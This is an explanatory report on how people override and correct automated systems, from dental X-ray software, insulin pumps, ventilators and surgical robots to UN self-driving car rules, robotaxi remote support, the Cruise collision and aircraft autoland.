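A clinician who can review a recommendation may still be unable to correct it. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (second edition, 2022) describes software that marks suspected tooth decay on X-rays. The dentist can delete or edit a mark, add one the software missed, and store the result with the image. An override standard should require at least these functions, and it should require that corrections last. If the software later reanalyses the same X-ray and restores a mark the dentist deleted, a colleague may drill a healthy tooth.

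### Whether clinicians should have to justify an override

Hospital software often requires doctors to enter a reason before dismissing a warning. The reason can help distinguish a deliberate decision from a misclick, and it lets the night doctor see why the day doctor ignored the dosing advice. If twenty doctors override the same recommendation because the patient is on dialysis, the developer learns that the software is failing to account for dialysis. A patient harmed by an override also has an interest in knowing why the doctor made it.

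The objection is that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes extra work, as in the labelling experiment in the International AI Safety Report. The number of warnings matters too. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. A doctor who gets 50 alerts a day, overrides 90 per cent of them and spends 20 seconds explaining each override loses 15 minutes a day. She will probably soon start selecting whichever menu entry is quickest, whether or not it is accurate.

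Making an alert hard to override can prevent risky prescriptions, but it can also delay treatment that patients need. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians that tested an alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians who met the alert, which was almost impossible to bypass, gave up 57 per cent of these orders, compared with 14 per cent under standard practice. The trial ended early because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed.

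It therefore seems best to let the override take effect first and ask for the reason afterwards. The log can record the time and settings automatically, and the clinician can add a brief reason once the patient is stable. For software that gives advice, a hospital could ask doctors to explain a rejection only for a few high-risk recommendations. It could also ask for reasons in a sample of cases where the doctor agreed, so that accepting the output isn't always less work.

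### Rules for devices that treat the patient

A physiologic closed-loop device measures something in the patient, compares it with a target and adjusts the treatment by itself. IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for developing the controllers in such devices. Its first edition included neural networks in its scope (IEC, 2007), so the standard covered some AI long before the AI Act.

Whether the standard applies can depend on what happens after a stop. The second amendment (IEC, 2020) gives the example of a pump that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls too low. That pump is outside the standard because it doesn't control the patient's oxygen level. If it also restarts the infusion when the level recovers, the standard applies. This boundary is sensible because an automatic restart relies on the device to determine when the patient is safe.

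FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) builds on the IEC standard and adds nonbinding recommendations for manufacturers seeking US approval. It gives no specific advice on machine learning, which the agency prefers to discuss with each manufacturer.

Under FDA's guidance, training should cover how to leave an automated mode, for instance when the treatment doesn't suit the patient's condition. When a device is in a fallback mode, nothing should impede the user from safely taking manual control. The manufacturer has to consider how fast users react, whether they can reach the necessary controls and what training they need. FDA doesn't specify a takeover time in seconds, which is reasonable because the guidance covers both ventilators and devices that warm or cool patients.

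The guidance uses the IEC standard's definition of a fallback mode, which is the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. This definition doesn't cover a person overriding a device that is working as designed, or faults that the device doesn't detect. A glucose sensor that has come off is easy to detect. But pressure from a sleeping patient's arm can make a sensor read too low while its figures remain plausible, so the pump withholds insulin the patient needs.

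In the FDA's example, a device that delivers a drug stops receiving sensor data. It notifies the user and switches to "open loop" mode, delivering the drug at a predetermined rate without feedback. The screen should show how much of the drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automation resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they have given in the meantime.

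A closed-loop device can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it, so that the usual alarm never sounds. Suppose a ventilator keeps a patient's blood oxygen at 95 per cent by raising the oxygen in the air it delivers from 30 to 80 per cent. The monitor shows a steady, healthy figure while the lungs are failing. FDA therefore wants the interface to show what the device is delivering and has delivered, with an alarm where necessary, and to warn users when the device is approaching its limits.

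If a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise danger and intervene, FDA expects human-factors test results showing that this reliance is an adequate safeguard. Ben Green asked government agencies for much the same proof. FDA also suggests practice sessions in which trainees experience failed alarms and their own complacency.

The IEC requires a means of logging the target, the controller's output, the controlled variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. The FDA suggests adding mode changes, inputs at the interface and the number of clinician interventions. With only the IEC minimum, an investigator might see that insulin delivery fell to zero at 2:10 a.m. but not know whether the algorithm stopped it or the patient overrode the algorithm.

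### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, so an algorithm can adjust the insulin pump up to 288 times a day. In AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor approves each dose, which is possible only with far fewer doses. With automated delivery, the doctor sets the limits in advance and the patient supervises. The patient usually also enters meals, because insulin works too slowly for the algorithm to wait until glucose rises.

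The patient has to be able to override the device, as does a parent if the patient is a young child. A school nurse or a partner may also need to suspend delivery if the patient is unconscious. Suspending delivery should therefore not require a password, but giving an extra dose should require one, because an extra dose given by an intruder or a curious sibling could kill the patient.

A standard would have to specify how much time an alarm must leave the patient to act. Suppose a patient's glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) each minute and the sensor reading lags 10 minutes behind blood glucose. If an alarm sounds at a reading of 100 mg/dL, the true value is already 80 and will reach 54, a level that doctors consider clinically serious, in 13 minutes. If sugar takes 15 minutes to work, even a patient who eats some at once is 2 minutes late. An alarm at a reading of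 120 would leave the patient 8 minutes to wake up and take sugar.

Stopping the pump would barely help during those minutes, because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. An effective override requires suspending delivery and eating sugar, and the device can only suspend delivery. This is why the FDA suggests limits on total delivery that count the drug the body hasn't yet responded to.

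Stopping an insulin pump is safe for a while, but without insulin the patient can become dangerously ill within hours. The usual fallback is a preset rate, and products differ in how they apply it. Tandem's Control-IQ system returns to the patient's programmed rate after 20 minutes without a sensor reading. Insulet's Omnipod 5 uses the lower of the programmed rate and the rate it has learned.

Losing the algorithm's lower rate can matter. Suppose a patient's programmed rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour, and the algorithm has cut it to 0.2 because she went for a long run. If the sensor then comes off and the pump returns to 1 unit, she gets five times as much insulin when she needs little. Over three hours she gets an extra 2.4 units, enough to lower her glucose by 120 mg/dL if each unit lowers it by 50. A standard could require the fallback to account for what the algorithm was doing just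 before it lost the sensor.

Returning to automated insulin delivery has its own risk. If a patient injected 3 units of insulin with a pen while the pump was off and doesn't enter them, the algorithm may respond to high glucose by giving the dose again. The device should prompt her to enter any injections before it resumes, as FDA recommends.

### AI-controlled ventilation

The German roadmap's intensive-care example is a ventilator that uses neural networks to wean a patient, which means reducing breathing support step by step until the patient can breathe alone. Ventilators that do this with fixed rules are already on the market. The AI version continuously measures the patient's condition, adjusts the settings and raises alarms. DIN and DKE let only a physician decide when to start weaning and when to remove the breathing tube.

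According to the roadmap, the operator should be able to modify the system's decisions at any time and take control if there is an error. Trained intensive-care nurses operate today's rule-based systems and consult a physician for certain steps. It makes sense to let any nurse on the ward increase support or take over manually, because too much support for an hour usually does less harm than too little. Reducing support faster than the software proposes is riskier and could require a physician.

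*In what time?* DIN and DKE give no limit, and two hazards lead to very different ones.

If a ventilator stops delivering breaths to a patient who can't breathe, the patient has only the oxygen left in the lungs. Lungs holding 1.5 litres of gas that is 40 per cent oxygen contain 0.6 litres of oxygen. A patient who uses 0.3 litres a minute would run out in two minutes, and harm would begin sooner. If a nurse takes 15 seconds to register the alarm, 40 to reach the bed, 30 to see what is wrong and 35 to connect a hand-squeezed breathing bag, she has used the whole two minutes. The ventilator itself therefore has to switch to a fixed breathing rate within seconds, with hand ventilation as the backup if that fails.

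If the software reduces support too quickly, the patient tires gradually, perhaps over an hour. The nurse has time to act, but the problem is harder to see. A tiring patient might go from 15 breaths a minute of 600 millilitres each to 30 breaths of 300. Both total 9 litres a minute, but roughly 150 millilitres of every breath never gets past the airways, so the air reaching the working part of the lungs falls from 6.75 litres a minute to 4.5. A nurse who sees only the total has no reason to intervene. She needs the rate and size of the breaths on the same screen to use her override.

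The two hazards also need different signals. Schlesinger's presentation on the roadmap lists the distinction between alarms and alerts among the interface questions that need clarification. A nurse can finish with another patient before responding to "weaning paused", but has to respond to "no breath detected" immediately. DIN and DKE add that a missed alarm can have much worse effects than an unnecessary one, and that developers should account for this difference in the measures they use to train and evaluate the system. DIN and DKE also suggest showing staff how reliable each alarm is, since people tend to trust such systems either too much or too little.

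After an override, the ventilator could return to the last level of support at which the patient was stable, keep its alarms on and leave weaning switched off. Because the physician decides when weaning starts, she should also decide when it resumes. But if a nurse overrides the system at midnight and the physician next looks at the patient at seven, the patient may spend seven more hours on the ventilator than necessary, with a higher risk of infection. A hospital could reduce the delay by letting the physician authorise one restart in advance, on stated conditions.

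A system that keeps learning would make overriding harder. DIN and DKE warn that users may not adapt quickly enough if the model changes often. A nurse who has learned that a ventilator misjudges patients with a particular lung disease knows when to step in. After an update, the ventilator may misjudge other patients instead. Their roadmap recommends checking the clinical as well as the technical effects of model changes, but says there are no provisions yet for how to do so.

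### Surgical robots

In most robotic surgery today, the surgeon sits at a console and moves the instruments herself. On the widely used da Vinci robot, the instruments move only while the surgeon's head is in the viewer. IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, is the safety standard for "robotically assisted surgical equipment". An IEC technical report, 60601-4-1, gives guidance on medical equipment with some degree of autonomy.

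Halting a surgical robot is often the right response, but an instrument that freezes while holding an artery may injure it when the patient moves. If the robot has cut a vessel that bleeds 200 millilitres a minute, and the team needs five minutes to detach the arms and open the abdomen, the patient loses a litre of blood. The surgeon at the console can't help if the console has failed, so the override has to include someone at the bedside who can release the instruments and control the bleeding by hand.

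Autonomous surgery has advanced furthest in the laboratory. *SRT-H* (2025), by Kim, Chen and colleagues, describes a robot that learned from recordings of surgeons and carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal. It succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The gallbladders were also outside the body, where organs don't bleed or move with breathing. One part of the system issues instructions in ordinary language, and a person can replace them, which is a useful form of override. A surgeon could say "move the left arm further left" without taking over both arms. Spoken corrections would be too slow to prevent a wrong cut, so the surgeon also needs a pedal or switch that stops the blade directly.

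A standard for surgical robots would have to define a safe state for each stage of an operation. The robot can withdraw its instruments before the first clip, and it can wait between clipping and cutting. Halfway through a cut, both may be unsafe, so the surgeon has to be ready to finish the cut herself. She must therefore watch closely enough to know where the blade is, which becomes difficult if the robot has worked well for the preceding forty minutes.

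### When manual control or the fallback failed

Several incidents show weaknesses in the parts of a device that are supposed to help when automation isn't enough. None of them required AI.

In 2023 Insulet corrected the Android app for its Omnipod 5 insulin system. When a user changed a dose and typed the decimal point first, the app could drop the decimal point. Someone who replaced a suggested dose with ".5" could receive 5 units, ten times the intended amount. A user could therefore be harmed by overriding automation that was working correctly. Test plans for overrides should cover all the ways people actually type values.

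In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly. The resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the insulin pump's battery and could shut the pump down earlier than expected. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. Automated delivery, manual doses and the preset rate all depended on the same battery, so losing power disabled both the automated system and its fallbacks.

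Philips warned hospitals in 2022 that an electrical fault could shut down some V60 ventilators, in certain cases without an alarm. A nurse can ventilate the patient by hand only if she knows the machine has stopped. An independent monitor on the patient would still detect the falling oxygen, but it would alert her later than a ventilator alarm would.

Medtronic recalled remote controls for some older insulin pumps because a nearby attacker could record the radio signal and replay it to deliver insulin. The remote let patients conveniently give themselves a dose, but the pump couldn't distinguish their command from a recorded copy.

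*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. In about one in ten, the team had to interrupt the operation to restart the system, switch to another surgical technique or reschedule. Switching technique was the most common of these, at 7.3 per cent of all reports. These interruptions show that surgical teams need to practise working without the robot. The reports can't be used to estimate how often robots fail, because hospitals don't report every event and the figures don't include uneventful operations.

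### Patients at home without a clinician

The international standard for critical-care ventilators is written for professional facilities, where patients may need continuous monitoring, according to VDE's *Particular requirements for basic safety and essential performance of critical care ventilators* (2025). Staff on a ward can respond to an alarm, but at home the patient may be the one who has to override the device.

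There are good reasons to limit how far patients can override an insulin pump. Low glucose impairs judgement, so people may be least able to use the pump's controls when they most need them. A frightened parent may give a second correction dose before the first has worked. Some people with diabetes deliberately skip insulin to lose weight, and an unlimited power to suspend delivery would make that easier.

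But patients also have information that the algorithm and the clinic lack. A patient may be about to go for a run, or may have just vomited the dinner that the pump gave insulin for. The clinic may not look at the data for weeks. If the device didn't let the patient reduce a dose in such cases, she would probably disconnect it and lose its protection entirely.

Reducing insulin and adding it carry different dangers, so the limits on overriding the pump can differ too. A patient should always be able to reduce or suspend insulin at once, while the doctor could set a ceiling on extra doses. A suspension should also expire, because a patient who suspends the pump and falls asleep could go without insulin all night. This is an exception to the rule that an override lasts until a person ends it. After two hours, for example, the pump could sound an alarm and, if nobody responds, resume insulin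 at a low preset rate. It should not return to automatic control, since the patient may have suspended it because the sensor was wrong.

Patients also need to be able to judge the software's advice. FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, even if similar software for doctors would be exempt. But as Covington notes, the guidance focuses on tools for professionals, so it doesn't set out what a patient should be able to review. For a recommended insulin dose of 6 units, a patient could review the glucose reading, the estimated carbohydrates in the meal and the insulin still active in the body. A patient who sees "90 grams of carbohydrate" beside a small salad can spot the error without knowing how the algorithm works.

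Human override can't be the main safeguard for a home ventilator if the carer can't respond in time. Suppose a patient can survive two minutes without support, and a parent in the next room needs three to wake up, reach the bed and connect a breathing bag. The family then needs either a second machine that starts by itself or a carer who stays awake in the same room.

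## Road vehicles and aircraft

A sleeping driver can't be the main safeguard for a self-driving car. Almost none of the EU AI Act applies directly to cars, but vehicle regulations cover this problem in unusual detail. They specify which driver actions override the software, how long the car waits for an unresponsive driver, and what it does next.

The rules depend on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering association SAE grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The European Union text of the UN rules on driver assistance classifies driver assistance systems as level 2. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the car drives only in the conditions it was designed for and has to reach a safe state without anyone's help.

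### Overriding an automated lane-keeping system

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, which is generally classed as level 3 automation. The system does all the driving on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version of the regulation capped the system's speed at 60 kilometres per hour, and the cap has been 130 since January 2023.

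The regulation separates overriding the system from switching it off. In an override, the driver's input takes priority while the system is still active.

| What the driver does | Immediate effect | Does the system switch off? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers with enough force for long enough | The driver's steering prevails | Yes, if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Brakes harder than the system | The driver's braking prevails, and the car requests a takeover | Only if the driver is holding the wheel |
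| Accelerates | The driver's input may prevail, within limits, and the car requests a takeover | Only if the input prevails and the driver is holding the wheel |
| Signals a turn | The car requests a takeover | No |
| Uses the off switch, for example with a double press | None beyond switching off | Yes, if the driver has control of the steering |

The conditions about holding the wheel prevent a tap on the brake from switching everything off while the driver's hands are in her lap, which would leave nobody steering. The steering threshold helps prevent the same problem when a driver dozes off and slumps against the wheel. Manufacturers must vary the threshold according to criteria that include whether the driver is attentive, which the car infers from her gaze or head movement.

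Accelerating is the weakest override. The regulation says only that it "may" prevail, and it must not make the system break other requirements, such as the minimum distance to the car in front. A driver who wants to get closer than that has to take over the driving.

The system may also weaken or suppress any of these inputs if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. For example, if a driver looks up from her phone, sees brake lights and swerves towards a car in the next lane, the software may keep her car in its lane. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent the collision. For a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour, a stationary car ahead meets that definition once it is within about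 130 metres.

These exceptions contradict the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system "at any time". GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a British proposal from May 2026 to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction. This change would hardly resolve the contradiction, because the system may also delay deactivation.

The exception is reasonable because a startled driver can easily steer into something she hasn't seen. But the sensors may detect a car that isn't there, and the software then blocks a swerve that the driver needs. Regulation No. 157 limits this danger by allowing suppression only when the driver's input creates the collision risk. It doesn't give her a second action to override the suppression. That is understandable when only one second is left, but it means the override depends on the accuracy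 of the side sensors. A test of the override should therefore include false detections.

### When the driver doesn't respond

When the system reaches its limits, it requests a takeover, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The sequence is:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It blocks films and other distractions on its built-in screens, and it keeps driving.
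2. Within 4 seconds it escalates the warning, which must now include vibration unless the car is standing still.
3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second squared.
4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car can't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

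At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers 361 metres during those 10 seconds. Braking at the normal limit takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. To stop before an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car therefore has to make the request at least about 520 metres ahead of it.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to regain the controls, although many in the German simulator study needed longer to check a mirror and the speedometer. The regulation allows for slow drivers by setting a minimum waiting time but no maximum, and by letting the driver take over during the manoeuvre. If there is a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre without waiting.

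The car must choose the stopping place that minimises risk under the circumstances, which could be a hard shoulder or its own lane. To be approved for speeds above 60 kilometres per hour, it must be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, because a stationary car in a fast lane is a serious hazard.

The car also checks whether the driver can respond. It requests a takeover if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It counts her as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns her for up to 15 seconds and then requests a takeover. A driver who fell asleep immediately after showing both signs could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at top speed, before the car began to stop. The software would be driving all that time, so this would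 be dangerous only if she had to take over.

An inspector can check nearly all of these rules with a stopwatch and a test track, which makes them easier to test than most other rules on human override.

### When there is no driver

A level 4 vehicle may have no one on board who can drive. The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, covers both these vehicles and level 3 cars. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it was expected to take effect about a month later. But the formal notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them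 do.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries that apply the UN regulation, such as Japan and the EU members, are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. A parallel text for a wider group, including the United States and China, is a template that each government can adopt or ignore.

The new regulation is less precise than No. 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) than on tests with a pass mark. It has to cover shuttles, lorries and robotaxis, and a 10-second wait may suit one but not another. The drawback is that two manufacturers can choose different waiting times and both gain approval if each persuades its assessor.

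Regulators are still debating when an automated driving system must switch off at the user's request. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals made in October by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council. For one class of system, the software would begin a handover only if it assessed the user as able to drive. It would then reduce its control gradually, and could increase it again if the car became unstable. If the user wasn't properly engaged when the time allowed ran out, the software could cancel the handover but would have to give the user the reason.

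Requiring a person to pass a gaze check before taking control keeps a drunk passenger from becoming the driver, but it also lets the software decide who is fit to override it. A sober driver in sunglasses might fail the check, so she needs a way to stop the car that doesn't depend on passing it.

Without a driver, most of the power to intervene passes to remote staff. A British paper in the same set of proposals sorts their work into four groups:

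- *Remote termination* disables the automated driving until someone lifts the ban.
- *Remote fleet management* means watching the vehicles without driving them.
- *Remote assistance* gives the software information while it continues to drive.
- *Remote driving* puts a distant person in control of the vehicle.

Only termination and remote driving are overrides in the full sense. A remote assistant who tells a robotaxi that it may pass a parked lorry influences its next manoeuvre but may not be able to brake if a child runs into the road. Companies often describe their vehicles as having "human support", which could mean any of the four.

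Remote assistance can also run short when many vehicles need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights faster than staff could answer them, and some vehicles held up traffic. If 200 cars send requests at once and 20 assistants need 30 seconds for each, the last car gets its answer after five minutes. The British paper suggests considering requirements for what a vehicle does when expected support doesn't arrive.

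### German and British rules

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle at any time but doesn't have to watch it continuously. If, for example, a delivery van blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must put itself in a state of minimal risk, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can then approve the manoeuvre.

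The supervisor can also request a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger someone. It can't refuse to be deactivated. German law thus gives stopping priority over movement, as do the rules proposed earlier for the warehouse robot. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must again put itself in a state of minimal risk.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that the law also requires a vehicle to enter that state when it reaches the limits of its operating range. This leaves it unclear whether the vehicle may ask a remote operator for help there and continue. A shuttle that meets sudden fog might have to stop on the road even when a capable remote operator is available.

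Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", who sits at the controls without driving, from journeys without one. The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. A takeover request must give the user enough time to take over, and the car must cope safely if they don't. The immunity ends when that time runs out, so a user who misses the request can become criminally liable. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and respond to problems.

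The Act leaves most figures to later regulations, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until then, lane-keeping systems approved under Regulation No. 157 fall under an older scheme based on a list of self-driving vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes this scheme.

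### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began its fallback of pulling over out of traffic. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

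A remote operator could hardly have prevented the dragging. If the car accelerated evenly to its top speed and then stopped abruptly, it covered those 6 metres in about 3.5 seconds. In that time the operator would have had to open the video, understand that a person was under the car and send a stop command. California's current rule that companies answer emergency crews within 30 seconds would not have helped.

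Regulation No. 157 doesn't cover robotaxis, but its requirements are specific enough to test whether rules would have stopped the Cruise car's fallback from starting. The regulation requires manual input before a car can move again after a minimum risk manoeuvre, but it lets the car drive off by itself after an emergency manoeuvre, which the Cruise car's first stop more closely resembled. A separate paragraph requires the system to respond to a collision as national traffic law demands, for instance by stopping, if a competent driver would have recognised the collision. That requirement would probably have made the Cruise car's second movement a violation, but it would have prevented the movement only if the software had understood what the car had hit.

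The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), have a similar weakness. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how vehicles leave a minimal risk condition, reports that the rules let a vehicle leave this condition only after a check confirms that its cause has gone. But the check can come from the vehicle alone, from a person on board or at a remote site, or from both, so software that has misclassified a crash may well pass its own check.

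A stricter rule would keep any vehicle still after contact with a person, or after an impact it can't classify, until a human has looked underneath or around it. Some cars would block a lane after hitting a traffic cone, but a blocked lane does far less harm than a moving car with someone trapped under it. Cruise moved in this direction in November 2023, when it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to collisions.

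The UN regulation calls the end state of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest and more accurate term. Three years after the collision, another of the British papers from October 2026 still listed what the vehicle must do after reaching that state as an open question.

Cruise's first written report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. An event log should record a fallback separately from the crash before it, so that nobody can describe one and omit the other.

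### Police and fire crews

In January 2023 a Cruise car approached the hoses at a fire in San Francisco, and firefighters standing in front of it couldn't get it to stop until they smashed a front window. In April 2022 another Cruise car had blocked a fire engine that was trying to pass a refuse lorry. The engine got through only after the lorry's driver ran back and moved the lorry. By August 2023 the city's fire chief had reported more than 50 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Cruise disputed one of the most serious allegations, that its cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died.

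California's new rules respond to such cases. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several powers and duties, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) records:

- Companies must provide a two-way voice link and respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds.
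- Crews must have access to a manual override on the vehicle.
- Local officials can close an area to automated vehicles electronically. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing or training standards.

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that each company's plan for emergency crews must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road, and that the company must support the crews' training.

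The manual override would have helped most at the fire, because a car creeping at 2 metres per second travels 60 metres in the 30 seconds that a company has to answer the phone. But a firefighter can use the override only if she can get into the car and find the control, which may differ between manufacturers. A standard should require the same control in the same place on every vehicle, much as machines have a red emergency stop button.

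The two-minute limit also covers only the company's instruction to leave, not the vehicles' departure, so a car trapped behind a fire engine can receive the order promptly and stay where it is. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that penalties apply when a vehicle blocks crews for more than 30 minutes. That may deter companies from abandoning a stranded car, but 30 minutes is too long for a patient in cardiac arrest, who needs help within minutes.

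The UN's draft guidance is broader about who may give orders. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), automated vehicles need strategies for responding to instructions from "road safety agents", such as to pull over, make way or avoid a road. The manufacturer can have the software recognise the instruction, have a remote worker intervene or let the agent drive the vehicle. The last option calls for an identity check, because otherwise someone could put on a reflective jacket, pose as an agent and take the vehicle.

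Officials can also override an entire fleet. On 17 November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars had driven through construction zones. The company, which had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, then stopped using them nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The order can only prevent later harm, as can a hospital's suspension of a faulty AI tool.

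### Whether a passenger should be able to override

In 2021 the shuttle maker Navya commented on a draft of the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, asking whether a means of overriding the system was mandatory, especially at level 5 (European Commission, 2021). Regulators and manufacturers have not settled whether an override must be available to passengers, who may be children, drunk or unable to drive.

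Passengers have a great advantage over remote staff because they are in the car. They can smell smoke, see that another passenger has collapsed, or notice that the car is heading into floodwater. They also bear the consequences if the software is wrong. A remote worker may be busy with another car, and can't intervene at all if the radio link fails.

But a frightened passenger who can take the wheel may be more dangerous than the fault she is reacting to. Inside Global Tech notes that the UN rules require safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and gives disabling the manual controls as an example of a safeguard. Some vehicles won't have manual controls. UN News reports that the forum amended about 90 existing regulations, partly to accommodate these vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* describes proposals to relax manual braking requirements for two categories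 of automated vehicle.

Much of the disagreement about override goes away if a standard treats steering and stopping separately. There is little need to let an untrained passenger steer. The EU rules instead let occupants request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the car at a place the software selects.

Even stopping the car can be dangerous. Suppose passengers press the button on 1,000 of a million trips, and the software has missed a real danger in 10 of those cases. If each stop in a live lane has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a crash, the 990 unnecessary stops cause about two crashes. If the car drives to a hard shoulder first and this cuts the risk to 1 in 5,000, they cause about one crash in every five million trips. These figures are invented, but they show why the button's overall effect on safety may depend on where the car stops. Driving to the shoulder also takes time, which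 adds to the danger if the battery is on fire.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. In 2024, men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car and harassed the woman inside, who needed it to move.

On European railways, when a passenger pulls the alarm on a moving train that has left the platform, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge it before the train brakes automatically. A driver who acknowledges the alarm can avoid stopping in a tunnel. A similar rule could work for robotaxis. Remote staff could postpone a requested stop until the next safe place, and if nobody answered, the car would pull over.

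### Aircraft

Some small aircraft already have a button that an untrained passenger can press to start an automatic landing if the pilot collapses. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, chooses an airport, makes radio announcements, lands and stops the aircraft. It can also start by itself. A pilot who recovers can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot. In December 2025, Autoland landed a twin-engined aircraft near Denver after a loss of cabin pressure. The operator said the two pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system in control.

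The passenger's button gives control to the machine, which is the opposite of an override. This makes sense when the passenger can't fly the aircraft and the software can. It would make less sense in a robotaxi, where passengers usually intervene because the software has gone wrong.

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system that saved the unconscious student pilot, takes control without the pilot pressing a button and returns it once the aircraft is clear of the ground. Ground-proximity systems on airliners normally only warn the crew. The student's aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so even an alert pilot who took two seconds to respond to a warning would have lost another 1,800 feet.

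Auto GCAS lets the pilot cancel a recovery, which is a drawback when he is conscious but disoriented. He may believe he is flying level while diving, mistake a correct recovery for a malfunction, and cancel it. Regulation No. 157 instead lets the car suppress a driver's input that would cause a collision. One reason may be that a fighter pilot has far more training than an ordinary driver and sometimes has to fly close to the ground on purpose.

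Neither aircraft system depends on machine learning. For functions that do, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper, which sorts applications by how much authority the human keeps:

| EASA level | What the AI does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Provides information or supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the human's direction | Full |
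| 2B | Decides and acts while the human supervises | Partial; the human can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the human when necessary | Limited; the human overrides after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The concept paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI, also limited to those levels, and took comments until February 2026. For now, EASA's guidance therefore assumes that a human can override the system at any moment.

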